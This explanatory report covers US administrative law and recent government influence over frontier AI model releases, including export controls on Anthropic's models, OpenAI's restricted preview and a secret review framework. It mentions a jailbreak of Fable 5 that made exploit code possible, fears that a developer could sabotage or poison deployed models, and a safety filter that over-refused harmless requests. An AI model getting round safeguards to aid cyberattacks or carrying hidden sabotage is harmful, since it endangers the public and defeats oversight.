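# Procedural legitimacy and public participation in rules governing AI model release

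## What is procedural legitimacy, and why does it matter for AI model release?

A decision has procedural legitimacy when the way it was made gives people reason to obey it, whatever its content. For example, the losing side in a court case has to comply with the judgment because a judge heard both parties and gave reasons, even if the loser is certain that the judge was wrong. US administrative law, which governs how government agencies act, applies much of this idea through two duties. Agencies must give reasons that a court can test, and they must usually let the public take part when they write general rules.

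Procedural legitimacy matters for AI because governments have begun to influence when developers release their most capable models, often without published criteria, public comment or written reasons.

### Frontier models and the ways of releasing them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced existing models. The set of frontier models changes constantly, since each new model can displace last year's leader. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, also uses "frontier" to mean the territory just beyond what the state can see, where officials know little more than what companies have chosen to tell them.

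Release means making a model available outside its developer. In a limited preview, only selected partners get the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in this way because of cybersecurity concerns. With paid access, customers use the model through an app or an interface that lets their own software send it requests, while the developer keeps control of the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude 4 as an example. An open-weight release gives the widest access, because the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that hold what the model learned in training, and anyone can download and run them. Meta released Llama 4 this way, as did the Chinese company DeepSeek with its R1 model.

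These forms differ most in what a developer can do after release. A developer who hosts a model can monitor its use, cut off a customer, repair a safeguard or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal to match access to capability, points out that the developer loses all of these controls over any downloaded copy of the weights. Whoever holds the copy can remove the safety mechanisms and pass the result on without the developer's knowledge. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Even a hosted release is only partly reversible, since shutting down the model prevents further misuse but does not undo earlier misuse.

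The form of release affects when procedure is useful. With a hosted model, a government could allow the release, collect evidence and step in later. With open weights, any hearing or explanation has to come before release. Because officials can reverse a mistaken hold but not a mistaken publication, they are always tempted to hold first and explain afterwards.

Holding back a release also has drawbacks, and they fall largely on people who take no part in the conversation between the agency and the developer. Tse and colleagues write that the benefits of open weights include independent audits, safety research that needs direct access to the weights, on-site use where sensitive data may not leave the premises, and a wider spread of economic power. Officials have no agreed standard to settle the matter, because nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models, according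 to Tse and colleagues. Zhang adds that government bodies recognize restricting open-weight releases as one of the strongest safeguards available but have no clear mechanism for deciding when to do it.

### Legitimacy, outcomes, authority and approval

When people disagree about the right answer and have no shared test for it, a decision's legitimacy has to depend more on how officials made it. How much procedure can contribute depends on what "legitimacy" means. Fallon (2020), in *Author's Response*, distinguishes three senses. A decision has moral legitimacy if it deserves respect, and typically obedience, even from people who think it mistaken. It has sociological legitimacy if people believe it deserves this, and legal legitimacy if it meets mostly legal criteria. Fallon counts fair procedure as one source of moral legitimacy, alongside democratic choice and just results. Procedural legitimacy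 is the moral legitimacy that comes from fair procedure alone.

Two hypothetical decisions show how procedural legitimacy differs from related concepts. In the first, "the threshold", an agency announces that every model scoring above a set level on a test of cyberattack skill must undergo government testing before release. In the second, "the hold", the agency tells one company that it may not release one named model.

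Suppose the hold is correct, and the model would have helped criminals break into hospitals. The company still received no reasons, so it cannot tell a sound technical judgment from a favor to a competitor. A decision can therefore have a good outcome without procedural legitimacy, and a fair procedure can lead to a bad outcome. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, draws a similar lesson from social media, using the sociological sense of legitimacy. Platforms gave far more people the means to speak and organize, but still faced a crisis over who had entitled a handful of companies to set the rules.

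Some philosophers would deny that procedure has this independent value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes instrumentalist views, on which procedures are at best a means to good results, and pure proceduralist views, on which only the procedure matters. Many philosophers combine the two. An instrumentalist could argue that if security officials reliably spot dangerous models, asking the public adds nothing. A related view bases the right to rule on superior knowledge, but critics answer that knowing best does not by itself entitle someone to rule.

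The encyclopedia also raises the harder question of whether officials could legitimately bypass the democratic process if it were failing to act on an enormous threat to life and the evidence about what to do were robust. For frontier AI, the evidence is the weak point. Hadfield notes that Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are convinced that AI poses existential risks, while Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them for work on neural networks, finds the concern ridiculous. Cyberattack skill is easier to measure than existential risk, so the argument from expertise is stronger for the hold than for AI policy at large, but it still requires someone other than the experts to have grounds for trusting the measurement.

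Legal authority is also separate from procedural legitimacy. An agency could spend a year developing the threshold, hold hearings in ten cities, and answer every objection, yet be unable to impose the threshold because Congress never gave it the power. Conversely, if Congress passed a valid statute letting an official block any model without explanation, the hold would be lawful, but the procedure would give people little reason to respect it.

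Public approval is also distinct from fair procedure, since voters might cheer the hold because they dislike the company. The sociologist Max Weber treated legitimacy as a matter of belief. Such belief helps explain why people obey, but it cannot show that they ought to. Fallon's example is the Nazi regime, which may have had considerable sociological legitimacy in 1930s Germany but had no moral legitimacy. Whether fair procedure makes people more willing to accept a decision is a separate, empirical question.

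### The Administrative Procedure Act in outline

In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets the default procedures for federal agencies. According to *Administrative Procedure Act*, an overview from the Administrative Conference of the United States, the Act's purposes include keeping the public informed of agencies' rules and letting the public participate in writing them. The Act also restated the law on how courts review agencies' actions.

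The *Administrative Procedure Act*, as published by the National Archives, defines an agency broadly as "each authority of the Government of the United States", with listed exceptions such as Congress, the courts, and military authority in the field in time of war. A body's age and size don't matter under this wording. The term "authority" is harder to apply, since a committee that only advises may not have any authority.

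Almost everything else in the Act depends on the difference between a rule and an order. A rule sets general requirements for the future, while an order decides a particular case. The threshold is a rule because it covers every developer whose model scores high enough, including future developers. The hold is an order, though the statute's wording makes this less obvious. It defines a rule as an agency statement "of general or particular applicability and future effect", which, read literally, includes a ban on one model's release. ACUS explains that the drafters apparently added "or particular" to cover actions such as setting rates and approving corporate reorganizations. Licensing decisions count as adjudication, the process that produces orders. The statute's definition of a license includes any "form of permission", so it readily covers a decision on whether one model may be released.

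The label matters to the developer and the public because the agency would normally have to follow section 553 of the Act before adopting the threshold. It would have to publish a proposal, take written comments and explain its final choice, a procedure known as notice and comment. The section has exemptions, among them military and foreign affairs functions and cases where the agency finds good cause to skip these steps. Congress can also add steps for a particular program, such as a hearing, and lawyers call the result hybrid rulemaking.

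The agency would have to do much less before issuing the hold. The APA requires something close to a trial only if another statute demands a decision "on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing". Otherwise the order is informal, and the Act prescribes virtually no procedure for informal orders, although they are by far the most common form of government action. The public has no right to comment on them. ACUS notes that agencies may also announce policy while deciding individual cases. An agency that cited the same test score in hold after hold could therefore establish a threshold that the public had never commented on.

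Courts can review both kinds of decision. Under sections 704 and 706 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, a court may review final agency action if no other adequate remedy exists. Final action is, roughly, a decision that ends the agency's process and has legal consequences. The court must set the action aside if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", if it exceeds the agency's statutory authority, or if the agency skipped a required procedure. The court bases its review on the record the agency had when it decided. An agency that cannot explain its decision risks having it set aside, whether it issued the threshold or the hold, so the duty to give reasons covers more decisions than the duty to hear the public.

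Both duties apply only when an agency has acted. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision to release a model. The article also reported that AI companies needed to keep the government happy. A company that shelves a model after officials object informally may have no order to challenge in court.

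An agency also needs a grant of power from Congress before it can act. Section 558(b) of the APA confines rules, orders and sanctions to the jurisdiction Congress has delegated. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) therefore treats agency authority as a legal hurdle for any scheme to license AI models. An analysis on the legal site Lawfare reviewed the national security statutes a president might use to make vetting compulsory and found none that offered a stable basis. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), avoids the problem by making pre-release review voluntary and disclaiming any licensing requirement.

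### The case for and against procedure

The simplest argument for procedure is that it brings in information. People affected by a decision often know things the agency does not, as Caputo (2025) observes in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, drawing on administrative law. Suppose the agency based its threshold on computing power instead of a cyberattack test. Before publishing the number, it would want to know how the threshold could fail. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* lists several ways: developers can structure their computing to stay below the threshold, more efficient algorithms weaken it, and further training that uses little computing power can change a model's capabilities without crossing it.

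Procedure also guards against favoritism. A threshold fixed in advance applies equally to the administration's friends and critics, whereas officials can impose an unexplained hold on whichever company is out of favor. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected in July 2026 that the White House's case-by-case approach lacked safeguards against abuse. It argued that even a strict vetting regime set up by Congress would require officials to publish their reasoning and allow critique and appeal.

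A further argument, based on respect, holds that people who must live with a decision are owed an explanation and a chance to respond, even if their response changes nothing. These people include the developer and the researchers and businesses that were waiting for the model. Another argument is that procedure helps judges and legislators hold an agency accountable. They rarely understand a technical field as well as the agency does, but they can check whether it gave its real reasons and looked at the evidence. Caputo regards such procedural requirements as a substitute for expertise that the overseers lack.

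One objection to these procedures is that they are slow, while AI develops quickly. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, says new models arrive "seemingly every other week", and open models catch up with closed ones within months. A rule normally cannot take effect until 30 days after publication, which is as long as the longest period of early government access under Executive Order 14409. Drafting the rule and reading comments take additional time, so a threshold that took a year to write might fit the previous year's most advanced models rather than the current ones.

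Secrecy is the second difficulty for an agency that wants to be open. The executive order calls for a classified benchmark, and the case for classifying it is obvious, because publishing the test would show adversaries which capabilities worry the government and how well it can detect them. Fully explaining the hold might also show people how to misuse the model.

The subject is also technically hard for officials, commenters and judges alike. Hadfield notes that researchers outside the leading companies cannot reproduce the largest models, so they have little independent evidence to submit. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Developers might therefore never be able to meet a requirement to prove safety, but if an agency had to prove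 its case on the record instead, it might lose even when it was right.

Finally, interested parties may capture the process. Official notices may reach only those already likely to take part, according to ACUS's *Public Engagement in Rulemaking* (2018). In this field, the best-informed participants are the companies that the rule would restrain. Closed procedures can also be captured. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* reports that the administration did not publish its framework for pre-release review, and that only the participating technology companies would know the details.

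The balance between these considerations depends on three questions. What do the duties to give reasons and hear the public require of an agency that restricts a model? When do those duties apply, given the exemptions for foreign affairs, military functions and urgent cases? And do they bind bodies with no track record, such as a new agency, a temporary task force or an industry self-regulatory organization?

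## How does the US government influence frontier model releases now?

Before 2026, US officials tested some frontier models but let developers decide whether to release them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. These agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May 2026 the department also signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

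By then officials were worried about models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, that could find and exploit serious software vulnerabilities on their own. Over the summer, officials went beyond testing and began to influence who could use new models and when. They used an executive order, private letters to one company, an informal request to another, and a framework they chose not to publish.

### Executive Order 14409

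President Donald Trump signed the order on June 2. He had backed away from an expected version in May because of concerns about regulation, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The signed order lets the government examine a model for up to 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier plan, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026).

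The order, as published in the Federal Register, gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark for measuring how capable a model is at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) must consult other officials before deciding how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

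The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will receive the model early. The 30-day period ends before the release to those partners, so the public could wait longer than a month.

The Congressional Research Service points out that the order doesn't define which models it covers, so developers can't tell whether theirs are included. Choosing the NSA makes a public definition less likely. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) expects the process to operate as a classified intelligence function rather than through public rulemaking. The government's main AI testing unit, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had worked more openly. Gizmodo notes that CAISI shares information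 about models' capabilities with the public.

The order disclaims any licensing requirement. It also creates no right enforceable against the government, so a developer that disputed the NSA director's designation could not base a lawsuit on the order itself.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners doing defensive cybersecurity work. On the evening of Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

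Lutnick used an is-informed letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that it needs an export license for a named item or activity. According to the text quoted by News Times (2026), Anthropic would need a license "until further notice" before sending either model abroad or to any foreign person anywhere. The restriction covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. Lawyers disagree about whether using a model over the internet counts as an export.

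Lutnick gave a reason in the letter, warning of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Freifeld, who saw a copy for Reuters. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* observes that he did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. He also restricted foreign nationals from every country, although the regulation he cited is about users from a defined set of countries. The public could read the letter only because Bloomberg published it on June 16.

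The two sides argued mostly about a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes the administration's account, as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5, and that Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. He considered the flaw serious enough to make a cyber weapon operable, and described the export control as a reluctant last resort against a company that had put its product ahead of safety. According to InfoQ (2026), he also wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable 5 to general release as soon as possible.

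Anthropic gave a very different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the jailbreak was narrow and the demonstration had found only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It also said that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new frontier releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position.

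The evidence published since then supports Anthropic's view of how serious the flaw was, but most of it comes from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. It also discloses that Fable 5 wrote code showing how to exploit one of them, a detail missing from Anthropic's first statement, and reports that every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Neither post addresses the alleged refusal to fix the flaw.

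The government has not published an assessment to compare with Anthropic's. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When members asked who had done the analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI. Yet Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true, since strong safeguards can still have a serious gap, but outsiders cannot check without seeing the government's evaluation.

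Kessler also confirmed that the letter had not gone through interagency review and said the law did not require it. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export license applications, but they do not have to sign off on an is-informed letter. Officials could therefore impose the license requirement with fewer internal checks than a license application would go through.

Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26 he let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for its own foreign employees and for organizations listed in an annex to a new letter. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he withdrew the license requirement for both models in a letter quoted by Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

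The export controls lasted 18 days, from June 12 to June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. News reports differ on how long the shutdown lasted. Bove (2026) gives two weeks, while The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* gives roughly three. The two-week figure fits Mythos 5 better, since the first organizations received approval to use it again after 14 days.

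In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though the filter also rejected more harmless requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, staff to support official testing, and computing power for joint research. Lutnick cited Anthropic's progress and its commitment to work on "protocols and standards", but other developers could not tell from this what would have been enough.

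### OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was still negotiating, two White House offices, one in charge of cybersecurity and the other of science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at first. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

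OpenAI agreed, and began the preview on June 26. The company said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it was limiting access at the government's request and had told officials which partners were taking part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described a larger government role in a memo to employees, writing that officials were approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026), which put the number of partners at 20. If the memo is accurate, officials were choosing individual users of a commercial product without any public criteria.

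OpenAI said publicly that this kind of access process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer systems. It went along with the request because it thought doing so was the quickest way to a broad release.

That release came on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light, but the White House maintained that it had neither approved nor disapproved the release. If that is true, a court would have little to review.

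### The unpublished framework

The agencies' 60 days ended on August 1. Three days earlier, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed the review process, the definition of a frontier model and whether the scheme was truly voluntary as still unresolved. On August 3 the White House said it had finished the framework on time, but it would not describe the contents. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

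The next day, officials went over the framework with a larger group of companies, including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller firms (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The public knows about the text only through people who were briefed on those meetings and spoke to the press. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the government's review of a model, developers would keep it in a high-security environment, limit their own employees' access and log everyone who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

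The framework covers the releases that developers can most easily reverse but leaves out open models, which nobody can recall once they are released. This exclusion may encourage open development, but it fits poorly with the aim of catching dangerous capabilities before they spread.

Companies that officials did not invite had to guess at the rules. Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners would be. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September a coalition from the left and right asked the White House to publish the text. The text was still unavailable on September 10, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

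Developers have used the review anyway. Altman said in September that OpenAI had put its Astra model through the process, which was not mandatory, "but we of course did it" (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Astra*). The administration has since reached a separate accord with six developers on audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The administration's AI task force met the companies on December 3 to set dates for carrying out the accord, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported.

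The table compares the procedures behind each step from June to August.

| Step | Who decided | Published criteria | Written reasons | Who had a say | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409, June 2 | President Trump; the NSA director sets the threshold | None for coverage; classified benchmark | General statement of purpose | Anthropic, by its own account | No enforceable rights under the order |
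| Letter restricting Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12 | Commerce Secretary Lutnick, without interagency review | None | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence, in a private letter | Anthropic, though the sides dispute what happened before the letter | No special route announced; Anthropic negotiated, and an outside company sued on June 23 |
| Letters lifting the controls, June 26 and 30 | Lutnick | None | Progress by Anthropic and a finding of adequate safeguards, in the June 26 letter | Anthropic, in private talks | None announced for organizations left off the June 26 list |
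| GPT-5.6 preview, June 26 to July 9 | Two White House offices asked; OpenAI agreed | None | General security concerns, reported by the press | OpenAI | None announced; OpenAI could refuse |
| Voluntary framework, August | Several agencies and White House officials | None; unpublished text | None published | Three leading developers on a draft, then other invited companies | None made public |

### The charge of de facto licensing

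Critics with very different politics have concluded that these steps amount to a licensing system without rules. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, accepts that no single step created such a system. It argues that together the steps let the president decide what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may have them. It warns that an administration could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee.

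The Cato Institute calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and considers it in some ways worse than open licensing. Cato also dislikes formal approval schemes and sees the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines as deeply flawed. But a drug company at least deals with an established process that ties decisions to specific risks. An AI developer facing an informal request has little to contest, and the public may learn of the request only from the press.

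Defenders of the order reply that participation is voluntary, and its text supports them. The Congressional Research Service also describes the order as stopping short of formal licensing. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026) quotes the head of the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, praising the order's "voluntary and phased approach."

Kessler's testimony considerably weakens this reply. When a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway. Because Kessler is in charge of export controls, developers have good reason to treat the invitation as a requirement.

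The June dispute is weaker evidence of coercion than critics suggest. Cato infers from it that companies that refuse the tests will probably face retaliation, but Anthropic had not refused. It had worked with the government to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and a person close to the company told Freifeld that officials had approved the release. If so, cooperation and even approval did not protect the company. Under a formal license, Anthropic could at least have cited the terms of its permission.

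The other defense is that dangerous details need secrecy. This is a persuasive reason to withhold the benchmark or a working jailbreak, but a much weaker one for withholding the framework, which is supposed to cover matters such as confidentiality, intellectual property protection and the choice of trusted partners. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, and the White House did not claim otherwise. An official told Axios that the administration would not necessarily share something with everyone just because it was unclassified.

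The Center for American Progress and Cato both want Congress to replace the current arrangement. The Center concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It would give the president a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Cato wants a statute limited to significant risks, with constitutional checks on regulators.

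Members of Congress have raised similar concerns. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), their June 18 letter to Lutnick, described the restriction as an apparently significant new use of export controls that raised questions for the wider AI industry. At the July hearing Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Republican Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", but he expected the government to write more rules on frontier model releases.

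## What reasons must an agency give for restricting a model?

An agency that restricts a model must be able to show a court the reasons it had when it acted, and those reasons must fit the evidence and the statute. Congress has exempted some decisions from this review, including many export controls, but the duty covers most of what agencies do. Little of this duty appears in the text of the APA. Section 555(e) requires "a brief statement of the grounds for denial" when an agency turns down a written request, and section 706 does not define "arbitrary" or "capricious". Judges developed the rest by asking what they would need to know to decide whether an agency had acted arbitrarily.

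### The Supreme Court's tests

The oldest requirement is that an agency must defend a restriction with the reasons it gave when it imposed it. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a company's managers from profiting on shares they bought while the company was reorganizing. The Commission based its order on earlier court decisions about the duties of people in positions of trust, but the Supreme Court found that those decisions did not support it. The Commission's lawyers also cited the agency's long experience with reorganizations, which the Court rejected as a basis for the order because the Commission had not relied on that experience when it decided. Lawyers for an agency that restricts a model therefore cannot defend the restriction with a new reason after the developer sues. They may, however, expand on a reason the agency gave at the time,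 as the Court explained in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020).

Courts usually test an agency's reasons under *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). A safety agency had dropped a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seat belts. It expected carmakers to install belts that owners could detach, so it doubted that the rule would save many lives. The Court found that the agency had never considered the obvious alternative of requiring airbags. It explained that a decision can be arbitrary because the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence, or gave one so implausible that neither a difference of opinion nor expertise could account for it. The Court also repeated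 its earlier statement that it would uphold a decision "of less than ideal clarity" if it could follow the agency's reasoning.

*FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) covers what an agency must explain when it changes a policy. The Federal Communications Commission had tolerated isolated swear words on the air and then began to treat them as indecent. The Court accepted its explanation. An agency must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for the new policy, but it does not have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one. It must give a more detailed explanation if the new policy contradicts its earlier findings of fact or if people have relied on the old policy. If officials tested a model, told the developer it could launch, and then ordered it withdrawn, a developer that had signed up customers in the meantime could demand the more detailed explanation on both grounds.

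The stated reason must also be the real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said he was adding a citizenship question to the census because the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Evidence indicated that he had wanted the question since early in his term and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Court accepted that a Secretary could reasonably choose to ask the question, but it sent the decision back to the department because the explanation was contrived.

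Courts are most lenient when an agency has to make scientific predictions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently buried nuclear waste would release no radiation, though nobody could be certain of that over thousands of years. The Court upheld the assumption and wrote that judges should be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science". A forecast of what criminals will do with a new model is a prediction of this sort. But the Commission had disclosed the uncertainty and explained why it found the assumption reasonable, so the case gives less help to an agency that announces a danger without explaining its reasoning. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts have also decided for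 themselves what a statute means, rather than deferring to the agency.

### How much evidence is enough

An agency needs only evidence that a reasonable mind might accept as adequate, even when the consequences for a company are large, and courts defer to the inferences it draws. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) reviewed the Defense Department's listing of the drone maker DJI as a "Chinese military company". The Secretary of Defense had concluded that DJI received help from the Chinese government, based on a news article. The article reported that Beijing had recognized DJI as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers", and that such centers receive subsidies and tax breaks. DJI's lawyers replied that the company had never received anything through this recognition. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington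 that hears many challenges to agencies, accepted the Secretary's inference.

DJI also complained that the Secretary had not listed Volkswagen or Nissan, which it said had the same recognition. Garcia answered that an agency must explain a departure from a position it has taken, but nothing suggested that the Secretary had ever considered those companies. AI developers often make a similar complaint that rival models are just as dangerous, as Anthropic did in June when it pointed to GPT-5.5. That argument would probably fail as a claim of unequal treatment unless the agency had considered the rival and chosen not to restrict it. It is stronger as a *State Farm* argument. If attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, a hold may reduce the risk very little, and an agency that never considered that possibility has missed an important aspect of the problem.

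An agency can fail to meet even a low threshold. On August 7, Chief Judge James Boasberg of the federal trial court in Washington blocked the same kind of listing for the Chinese biotechnology company WuXi AppTec. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), he found that all three of the Defense Department's rationales were factually deficient and that the listing was therefore probably arbitrary.

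DJI also won on one point. The Secretary had blacked out his entire explanation for finding that DJI contributes to China's defense industry. The trial court upheld the finding on the unclassified record alone and saw no need to review the full report. The D.C. Circuit ruled this an error and sent the case back. The statute behind the list lets the government show classified material to the judge privately. An agency that relied on a secret cyber benchmark might therefore keep the tasks from the public, but it should expect to let a judge read enough to check the result.

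### Anthropic's case against the Department of War

*Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) is the fullest application of these tests to a frontier developer, though it concerns military purchasing rather than model release. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided the case on August 27. The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models "for all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to allow two of them, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree.

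On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On March 3 he formally designated the company a risk, which shut it out of contracts involving national security systems. The statute he cited covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert such a system.

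The government argued that the court should not review the ban on contractors because Hegseth plainly lacked the power to impose it and so could not have meant it. Lin treated the post as final agency action, reasoning that judicial review would lose its purpose if courts declined to review actions an agency had no authority to take.

The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. He dated it March 2, after both Trump's order and Hegseth's post. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, that the model might "drift", and that the department would depend on a black box controlled by a hostile company. He also wrote that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

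Anthropic answered with evidence, which the government did not rebut. The company cannot reach, change or switch off a model once the department has deployed it, and a deployed model does not change on its own. The department and its suppliers also test each new model before using it. The record contained no explanation of how a back door would work or why this testing would miss it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model and relied instead on a loss of trust. Lin found the original reasons implausible and contrary to the evidence, two of the four *State Farm* failures.

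Hegseth could use the statute only if "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available", and he had to tell congressional committees which measures he had considered. He sent six identical notices that did not discuss any. The department could have stopped buying from Anthropic, which had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. In court, the department argued that ordinary purchasing rules would not cover Anthropic as a subcontractor. Michael had not mentioned this concern, and under *Chenery* an agency must defend its decision on the grounds it gave when it made the decision. Lin also noted that the ordinary rules appeared to cover subcontractors.

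The department had also broken its own regulation, which calls for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who was in charge of research and engineering, explained that his office had taken over the job for AI because of its expertise, but nobody had amended the regulation. Following the regulation would have given the assessment to someone who was not in the middle of a contract dispute with the company.

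The department's stated reasons changed during the case. Michael swore in a March 17 declaration that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter or shut off Claude before or during a military operation. In a second declaration a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from model updates. By the time the two sides asked for a final ruling, the department feared that Anthropic might "poison" a future version, and its lawyers wrote that real-time access to deployed models was not its "true concern".

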